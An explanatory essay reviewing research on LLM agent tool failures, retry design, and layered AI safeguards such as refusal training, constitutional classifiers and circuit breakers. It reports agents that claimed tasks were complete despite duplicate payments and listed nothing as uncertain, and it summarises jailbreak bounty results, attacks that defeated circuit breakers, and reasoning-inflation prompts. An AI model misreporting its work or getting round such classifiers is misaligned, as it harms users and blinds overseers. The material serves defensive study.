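Most tool failures don't involve a payment, and a retry may only waste time. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after a tool fails. They placed a proxy between the agents and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The proxy could return an error, alter the output, delay the reply or never answer.

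To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source tool projects. Of the faults they then used, 71% were explicit errors, and 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until somebody fixed the cause. Public bug reports probably overstate the share of permanent faults, since people are less likely to report a fault that disappears on the next attempt.

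The experiment used two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: no proxy, a proxy that changed nothing, and a proxy that injected faults. That makes 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the results out of 10.

Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. Over 90% of the runs with faults still ended with an answer, so a user would usually have received a poor answer rather than an error message.

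None of the frameworks repeated failed tool calls automatically, which left the choice to the model. After 1,302 failed calls, the agents responded as follows:

| Framework | Retried the same tool | Switched to another tool | Gave a fallback answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% |

MCP-Bench prompts the model for a new list of tool calls in each round, which encourages it to try another tool. LangChain and OpenAI's framework end the run when the model writes text without requesting a tool, so the model can easily stop and answer.

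The retries had little chance of success because 99.5% of the faults that occurred were permanent. Each permanent fault applied to every tool for the rest of the run, so switching tools couldn't avoid it. In practice, another tool often works when one is broken, so the experiment may understate how useful switching is.

The models seldom seemed to recognize that a fault was permanent. In the written reasoning that the researchers examined from MCP-Bench, the larger model often guessed that it had formatted the request incorrectly and tried again with a small change. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. Coding agents also repeat test commands, but they may have changed the code between runs.

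A fallback answer can hide the failure from the user. In one run, an agent did unit conversions from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. That is harmless if the arithmetic is right, but an agent that answered a question about today's exchange rate from memory could give an outdated figure. Answers without tool evidence were almost as common in runs without faults as in runs with them, so faults aren't their main cause.

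LangChain completed the most runs with faults and OpenAI's framework the fewest. Their agents responded to failures in similar ways, so those responses don't fully explain the difference between the frameworks. MCP-Bench's scores fell further than LangChain's, but its agents made more tool calls and met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain's. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence that the framework has an effect suggestive.

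### Whether larger models cope better

The study's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The larger model completed fewer of the runs with faults (91.1%, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one). But it also completed fewer of the runs without faults, which accounts for half of the gap, and the other half is small enough to be chance.

The main test compared how much of its fault-free score each model kept under faults. The difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Average scores under faults were about 40% of the fault-free level, so that interval includes both a large advantage and a large disadvantage. The test found no effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

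The comparison was also narrow. Both models belong to one family and had nearly equal scores without faults, so the tasks hardly distinguished them. Eighteen of the larger model's 20 incomplete runs reached the 50-minute time limit, which may reflect its speed on the desktop computer that ran both models more than its handling of errors. The experiment also had too few temporary faults to test whether a larger model is better at deciding when a retry is worthwhile.

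Other results suggest that the choice of model matters for some faults. In Li's tests, the strongest models avoided nearly all duplicates after a lost reply, while GPT-4.1 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash often caused them. In RetryBench, the misleading label affected Luna but not Sol or Terra. These comparisons rank models by capability, not size, so they don't directly test the claim about scale.

The model mattered much less when a lookup couldn't reveal what had happened. The nine models had duplicates in 74–85% of runs with a request delivered twice, and eight of them were within one percentage point of one another. Li attributes 53% of the explained variation in duplicates to the model when a lookup could reveal what had happened, but only 8% when it couldn't. In the second case, Li attributes 81% to what the service offered, mainly whether it accepted a key.

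### How retries multiply

A model that asks for another attempt may not know how many have already taken place. Consider a tool that summarizes documents by calling a language model. If the provider is down and three layers of software each make three attempts, the requests multiply:

1. The client library sends the request three times and reports a failure.
2. The framework that called the library tries again twice, which brings the total to nine requests.
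3. The agent's model reads the error and requests the tool twice more.

The total is

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

If each of the 27 attempts timed out after 60 seconds, the user could wait 27 minutes. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that every layer retries the same kind of failure. Strands makes up to six attempts, but only for throttled calls. If the client library also made three attempts each time, one throttled call could become 18 requests.

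Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, measured how long two widely used Java frameworks took to report a failure when a simulated provider never answered. Spring AI took 243 seconds, after four attempts of 60 seconds, and LangChain4j took 181 seconds, after three. Each framework has only one retrying layer by default, but a programmer can easily add a second by wrapping its calls in a general retry library. Even without a second layer, a model that requested the Spring AI tool three times would keep the user waiting for about 12 minutes.

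Retrying doesn't help if the failure isn't temporary. LangChain4j sent a request three times when the provider had reported success but returned an unreadable reply, and a commercial provider could bill for all three attempts.

Hidden retries are more harmful when the tool changes something. Li tested a client layer that repeated calls up to three times after timeouts and server errors without telling the model. The share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If a payment went through but the reply was lost, the client charged the customer again before the model received any message.

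### One deadline and one retrying layer

The usual solution is to let one layer retry and turn off retries in the others. Klymenko built such a layer and placed it beneath both Java frameworks, where it handles the network requests. The frameworks' own retries are set to zero, and their timeouts are longer than the layer's total time budget, so they don't interfere.

Before each retry, the layer checks that the attempt can finish in time:

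time elapsed + wait before the retry + timeout of the next attempt ≤ total budget

With a budget of 60 seconds and a timeout of 20 seconds per attempt, a call to a dead provider might go like this:

1. The first attempt times out after 20 seconds.
2. The layer waits 1 second and tries again. The second attempt times out at 41 seconds.
3. A third attempt, after a 2-second wait, could last until 63 seconds. That is over the budget, so the layer reports the failure at 41 seconds.

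The deadline also has to cover repeated requests from the model. If the model calls the same tool again, the agent framework should pass on the remaining 19 seconds instead of starting a new minute. In this example, 19 seconds is too short for a full attempt, so the framework can refuse the call immediately and return the reason to the model.

In the tests, all three Java clients with the new layer stopped trying to reach the dead provider after about 10 seconds. Most of that improvement came from the layer's shorter timeout, which was 3 seconds for each of three attempts. With a 60-second timeout, three attempts would still take about three minutes. But the short timeout also made a call to a healthy provider fail after three attempts, because the provider took 8.5 seconds to start its reply. With a 10-second limit, the same call succeeded on the first attempt.

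Wrapping the model call in a new retry function worked in Strands, but Strands recorded three attempts as one slow call, so its monitoring showed no retries. Tip therefore separated the code that makes a single attempt from the code that decides whether to make another. An application can now replace Strands' own retry loop with a single loop that also handles timeouts, and every attempt still appears in the monitoring data. Tip demonstrated this change but didn't measure its effect on failures or waiting times.

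Both designs normally stop retrying once the application has received part of a streamed reply, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. The combined text could then begin with one answer and end with another.

### Dividing the decisions

Software is better suited to decisions that depend on records, counts or timing, while the model is more useful for those that depend on what the user wants.

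| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which key to send with a retry | Software | The original request already has the key |
| How often to retry and how long to wait | Software | One layer can count all attempts and enforce the deadline |
| Whether a request is new or a repeat | Model or user | Two identical charges may both be intentional |
| Whether to switch tools or accept a partial result | Model | It depends on the purpose of the task |
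| Whether to repeat an action with an unknown outcome and no key | A person, if a duplicate would do serious harm | Neither software nor the model may be able to find out what happened |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts several of these decisions into a wrapper around the agent's tools. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits and looks up the result. It retries, with the same key, only if the lookup shows that the action didn't happen. If the result is still unclear, it doesn't retry but checks again, up to a limit. The wrapper greatly reduced duplicates in simulated tests with one model. However, the comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the tests show an improvement only over a careless agent.

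The wrapper builds its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. Two intentional $40 charges in the same period could therefore have the same key, and the service would ignore the second. If the model requested the original charge again in a later period, the wrapper would create a new key and the customer could pay twice. An invoice number avoids both errors. The model or the user identifies the invoice once, before the first attempt, and the software keeps that number with the request.

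Protective software can also make the model less careful. Li tested a layer that notified the model that it would check before any identical retry. With this layer and slow requests, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The check couldn't detect a request still in progress, so the notice was falsely reassuring. When a service offered no lookup, the strongest models asked the operator for help in 87% of runs with these faults, and duplicates were less common than with a lookup.

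The final report to the user shouldn't depend on the model alone either. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The framework records every timeout and retry, so it can add any action with an unknown outcome to the report.

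## Safeguards inside and around the model

An idempotency key prevents a second $40 charge, but it can't detect whether the first charge was part of a fraud. That depends on what the payment is for, which only a control that interprets meaning can assess. AI developers mainly build such controls by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers on its input and output, or changing how its internal activations respond to harmful content.

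### Refusal training

Developers give the model harmful requests during training and reward replies that decline them. This changes the model's parameters, so a refusal comes from the same calculation as any other reply. This safeguard needs no separate program, adds almost no computation per request, and can prevent a harmful answer before the first word. But an operator can't adjust it by changing a number in a file, as they can a memory limit.

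Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a large set of synthetic jailbreaks on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of them. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without this training, so the figure applies to determined attackers, not to people who just ask for something dangerous.

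### Classifiers on input and output

Sharma and colleagues added two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. They trained both from a "constitution", a list of rules that allows high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals.

1. A language model generates prompts and replies that fit each rule, both harmful and harmless.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak styles.
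3. The researchers train the classifiers on the results, along with a large supply of ordinary text so that they don't block too much.

When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

The output classifier has to work while the reply is appearing, because nobody can take back text that a user has already read. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimates after the first four tokens are, in order, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70 and the threshold is 0.60, the user receives three tokens and the reply stops. A lower threshold stops harmful replies earlier but also cuts off more harmless ones.

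### Representation-level circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model unable to continue a harmful reply once it had begun. Their method permanently changes the model's parameters. It has no counter, timer or half-open state, and shares only its name with the software circuit breaker.

The training compares the activations of the original model, h_old, with those of the model in training, h_new. It minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

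- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))
- on harmless text, ‖h_old − h_new‖

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term therefore pushes the model's internal state on harmful text away from the state that used to produce a harmful reply. The second term keeps the model's state on harmless text close to the original, so the model stays useful. The harmless set also includes refusals. Leaving them out made the model more robust but less capable.

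Zou and colleagues reported that the method reduced compliance with harmful requests by about 90% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over several kinds of attack, with little loss of ability. They also reported strong resistance to attackers who change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that this kind of attack succeeded every time after a few simple changes. The attack requires direct access to the model, which users of a commercial service don't have, so the result matters most for models that anyone can download. Schwinn acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other settings but concludes that the original claims may have been too strong.

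Zou and colleagues also considered reading the activations without changing them, and stopping the reply if the activations indicated harm. Anthropic later built its second generation of classifiers partly on that idea.

### Testing Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are a useful case because the company published figures on attacks blocked, requests refused and computing used. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

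#### The first generation

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. About 183 people took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten prohibited questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

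None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, although nine had answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which is far too much for a product.

The researchers then built a cheaper version with fewer false alarms. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The long human test used the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

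Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a later public demonstration, in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak the model. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration made attacks easier than usual, because an automatic grader told participants at once how well they had done and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

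#### The second generation

A reply can look harmless on its own but be dangerous when read with the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together. This made the system more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for a first check that needed less.

Cunningham and colleagues chose a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

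The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. For those exchanges, the system blocks the reply if a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores is too high.

Testers attacked four versions. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

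| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

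Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The four tests also used different models and, in some cases, different questions and rewards. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts working outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

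Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, using the 0.38 points from 2025 as the baseline. The drop from the first row of the table is about a third.

### Four hazards

The two kinds of control have access to different evidence, so each is nearly useless against some hazards.

| Hazard | What an infrastructure control can observe | What a model-level safeguard can observe |
|---|---|---|
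| Endless agent loop | Number of calls, time and tokens used | Repeated requests, if it receives the history |
| Harmful text answer | Length of the reply and the time it took | What the reply means |
| Private data sent to a permitted address | Destination and amount of data | The data and the user's wishes, if it receives both |
| Memory leak | Memory in use | The command, and perhaps the program's code |

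A counter has plenty of time to stop an endless loop. If each call costs 2 cents, a cap of 50 calls limits the loss to a dollar. But the counter can't tell a pointless loop from slow progress, and this cap would have cut short a series of 56 test runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded. A classifier that judges one action at a time would approve every call, because each is harmless. One that reads the whole history could notice the repetition, but it would have to work out whether the agent had changed anything between calls.

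Infrastructure controls can't identify a harmful answer from what they measure, since dangerous instructions can be the same length as a recipe. Refusal training can act before any text appears, and an output classifier can act partway through if the surrounding software promptly acts on its decision. In Anthropic's prototype test, one apparent universal jailbreak was actually a programming error in the surrounding software. After the classifier had correctly flagged a reply, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or about 2.6 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

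Private data is the hardest of the four because a completed upload is irreversible and both kinds of control may allow it. The network rules allow the address. A cap on upload size might stop a copy of a whole database, but it wouldn't stop a password, which takes fewer than 100 bytes. A classifier can block the upload only if it receives the data itself and the upload waits for its result. If the task doesn't require the data, file permissions can keep the agent from reading it in the first place.

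A memory leak can grow too fast for any reviewer to stop it. At the fastest memory growth in the AgentCgroup study, a leak would fill a 2 GB container in under a second. A memory limit works however fast the leak grows. A model that reviews the code beforehand might spot the leak and prevent it, but it can't help once the program is running.

### Tokens and money

Safeguards inside and around a model both address excessive use. The security organization OWASP defines this hazard in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* as an application letting users run a model excessively and without control. This can make the service unavailable or cause "denial of wallet", where an attacker runs up costs that the company has to pay. OWASP recommends limiting input size, request rates, running time and queued actions, and training models to detect hostile requests.

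Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications that use language models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking and data on 6,639 incidents made up the other 25%. The votes drove the rise, so it is better evidence of growing concern than of growing damage.

#### Why one request can cost so much

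An agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth turn processes 200,000, and all 100 turns together process

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens.

Providers often charge less for text they have processed recently, but the total cost still grows much faster than the conversation. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an OWASP example in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100. No single request is large enough to trigger a limit.

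Reasoning models can also use many tokens on a short question because they produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) examines prompts designed to make this reasoning very long. It separates a request's tokens into input, reasoning and answer, and explains that the provider's computing cost grows faster than the length of the reasoning. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) tests another way to lengthen reasoning, using 210 prompts on five models. It also counts reasoning tokens separately, which matters because a request with a short visible answer can still be expensive. Some of these prompts read like ordinary text, and *Inducing Overthink* (2026) notes that at least one earlier attack of this kind is particularly difficult to detect.

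A classifier for weapons questions isn't designed to block such a prompt, since neither the question nor the answer is dangerous. Developers can train a model to reason briefly about easy questions, which also saves money on normal traffic. But training only makes long reasoning less likely, while a token cap sets a maximum length.

#### What caps cut off

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens, including reasoning. A typical request uses 800 output tokens and costs 0.8 cents. An inflated one uses 30,000 and costs 30 cents. A user who stays within a limit of 1,000 requests an hour can cost the company $300 an hour instead of $8. A cap of 4,000 output tokens per request limits the cost to $40 an hour.

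The cap also applies to a difficult legitimate question that needs 12,000 tokens. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the user pays for 4,000 tokens and gets no answer. If it reaches the cap in the middle of a tool call, the request is incomplete and the framework can't carry it out. Retrying with the same cap will probably cost the same and fail the same way, so the program needs to raise the cap, simplify the task or report the failure.

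A spending cap covers many requests, and its accuracy depends on when the software checks it. Suppose an operator allows $100 a day and has spent $99. If 50 agents check the total at the same moment, all of them find $1 left, and with requests that use up to 30 cents each, they could spend another $15. The software can avoid this by reserving each request's maximum cost before it starts and releasing whatever the request doesn't use. Only three of the 50 requests could then start.

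If all customers share a single spending cap, an attacker can use up the budget and cut off service for everyone else. Giving each user a separate cap limits that damage. On long tasks, warning the agent when it has used 80% of its budget can leave it enough to save its work.

The security company Forcepoint simulated an agent whose source kept suggesting new topics to research, SC Media reports. Without protection, the agent reached the ceiling of 500 tool calls that Forcepoint had set for the demonstration, at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a "circuit breaker", it made one call, at a simulated cost of 2 cents. Forcepoint uses "circuit breaker" in yet another sense, for a mechanism that stops the agent's own run when its tasks multiply too quickly. SC Media's account gives no comparison with a legitimate research task, so the simulation doesn't show how often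 the same limits would stop useful work. Forcepoint had not found a real case of this scenario.

Counting requests alone misses most of these costs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, says the new entry calls for token-counting controls, spending caps and circuit breakers for agents.

### When two layers fail together

If a model-level safeguard and an infrastructure control miss different things, using both seems safer than using either. Engineers call this defense in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which multiplies the layers' miss rates. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and another misses 10%, together they miss

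0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

This holds only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past the first layer has the same 10% chance as any other of getting past the second. If every attack that the first layer misses also gets past the second, the combined miss rate is 5% and the second layer adds nothing.

For cases in between, the combined rate depends on the correlation φ between the two layers' misses:

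combined miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation between misses | Attacks missed by both layers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 |
| 0.014 | 59 |
| 0.43 | 331 |
| 0.69 (highest possible for 5% and 10%) | 500 |

The middle two correlations come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang tested five checks on the actions an agent proposes. One was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges, much like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Yang measured how many of 560 dangerous actions got past each check and each pair of checks.

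The patterns missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Independent failures would give a combined rate of 1.4%, and Yang measured 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together but missed 5.2%. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(combined miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

where the average is the geometric mean. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent layer. Using judges from different companies helped little.

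The near-match for the patterns doesn't prove that they fail independently of the judges, and Yang's separate test for independence was inconclusive. The patterns missed 52.9% of one set of actions they weren't designed for, and a layer that weak adds little even if its failures are independent. The patterns also match the text of an action, so they aren't an infrastructure control like a memory limit or a network block. No comparable measurement covers judges combined with that kind of control.

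#### Why failures coincide

Some attacks are simply harder to detect. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard. One layer misses 1% of the easy attacks and 41% of the hard ones, for an average of 5%. The other misses 5% and 55%, for an average of 10%. Even if the layers are independent within each group, together they miss

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.55 = 0.023, or 2.3%.

That is more than four times the 0.5% given by simple multiplication. In Yang's data, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' extra shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

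Layers may also fail together because they are built similarly. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that a model with additional instructions or more safety training is still a single layer, because the same model has to interpret everything. Layers that use different evidence are more likely to fail separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and their external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing dangerous material from a model's training data and adding representation-level circuit breakers resisted some attacks better than filtering the data alone.

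Layers can also share a computer. If a classifier and a spending cap both depend on one database, an outage of that database can disable both, even though they work differently.

An attacker can deliberately make safeguards fail together by searching for a prompt that gets past all of them. If the true combined miss rate is 0.5% and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 1,000. Limiting attempts per account can therefore make a classifier more effective, even though the limit itself can't detect attacks. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit. Anthropic notes that in normal service, unlike in its demonstration, it could also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

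#### Either check or both

The arrangement of two checks matters as much as their number. The multiplication assumes that either check can block a request alone. In a cascade, the second check examines only what the first has flagged, so both must detect an attack. With independent miss rates of 5% and 10%, a cascade misses

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

A cascade reduces computation and false alarms, and developers compensate for the extra misses by making the first check very sensitive. Anthropic's second-generation system works this way, with a probe as the first check. An attack that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the full classifier, so counting the two as separate layers would overstate the protection.

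### The case against another layer

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for using multiple protections because no single safety technique is reliable enough. But each added protection has drawbacks, and it helps less as the earlier ones improve.

A service might receive 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its first layer might miss 5 of those. A second, independent layer with a 10% miss rate would catch 4.5 of the 5 on average. At the correlation Yang found between judges, it would catch only 1.7. If the second layer also refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, it blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile for weapons questions, where one missed request could be catastrophic, but hardly for mild insults.

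False alarms add up when any layer can refuse a request. Five independent layers that each refuse 0.5% of harmless requests will together refuse about 2.5%. The total is lower if the layers tend to refuse the same harmless requests, but such layers may well miss the same attacks too.

More layers also mean more programs that can break. If each of five checks works 99.9% of the time and fails closed, and their outages don't overlap, the checks alone make the service unavailable for about 44 hours a year. With one check, it would be about 9 hours. Making the checks fail open avoids those outages, but requests then go through unchecked by any layer that is down.

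False assurance may be the most serious problem. An operator who multiplies miss rates of 5% and 10% expects 50 misses in 10,000 attacks but could face 331. Believing the lower figure, the operator might give an agent wider network access or stop reviewing its work.

Better results for one layer can be misleading in the same way. Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns, which reduced the patterns' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a human reviewer as misses. The new rules stopped none of the dangerous actions that had got past any group of three judges. An operator can discover this only by running all the layers on the same requests and counting the attacks that every layer misses.
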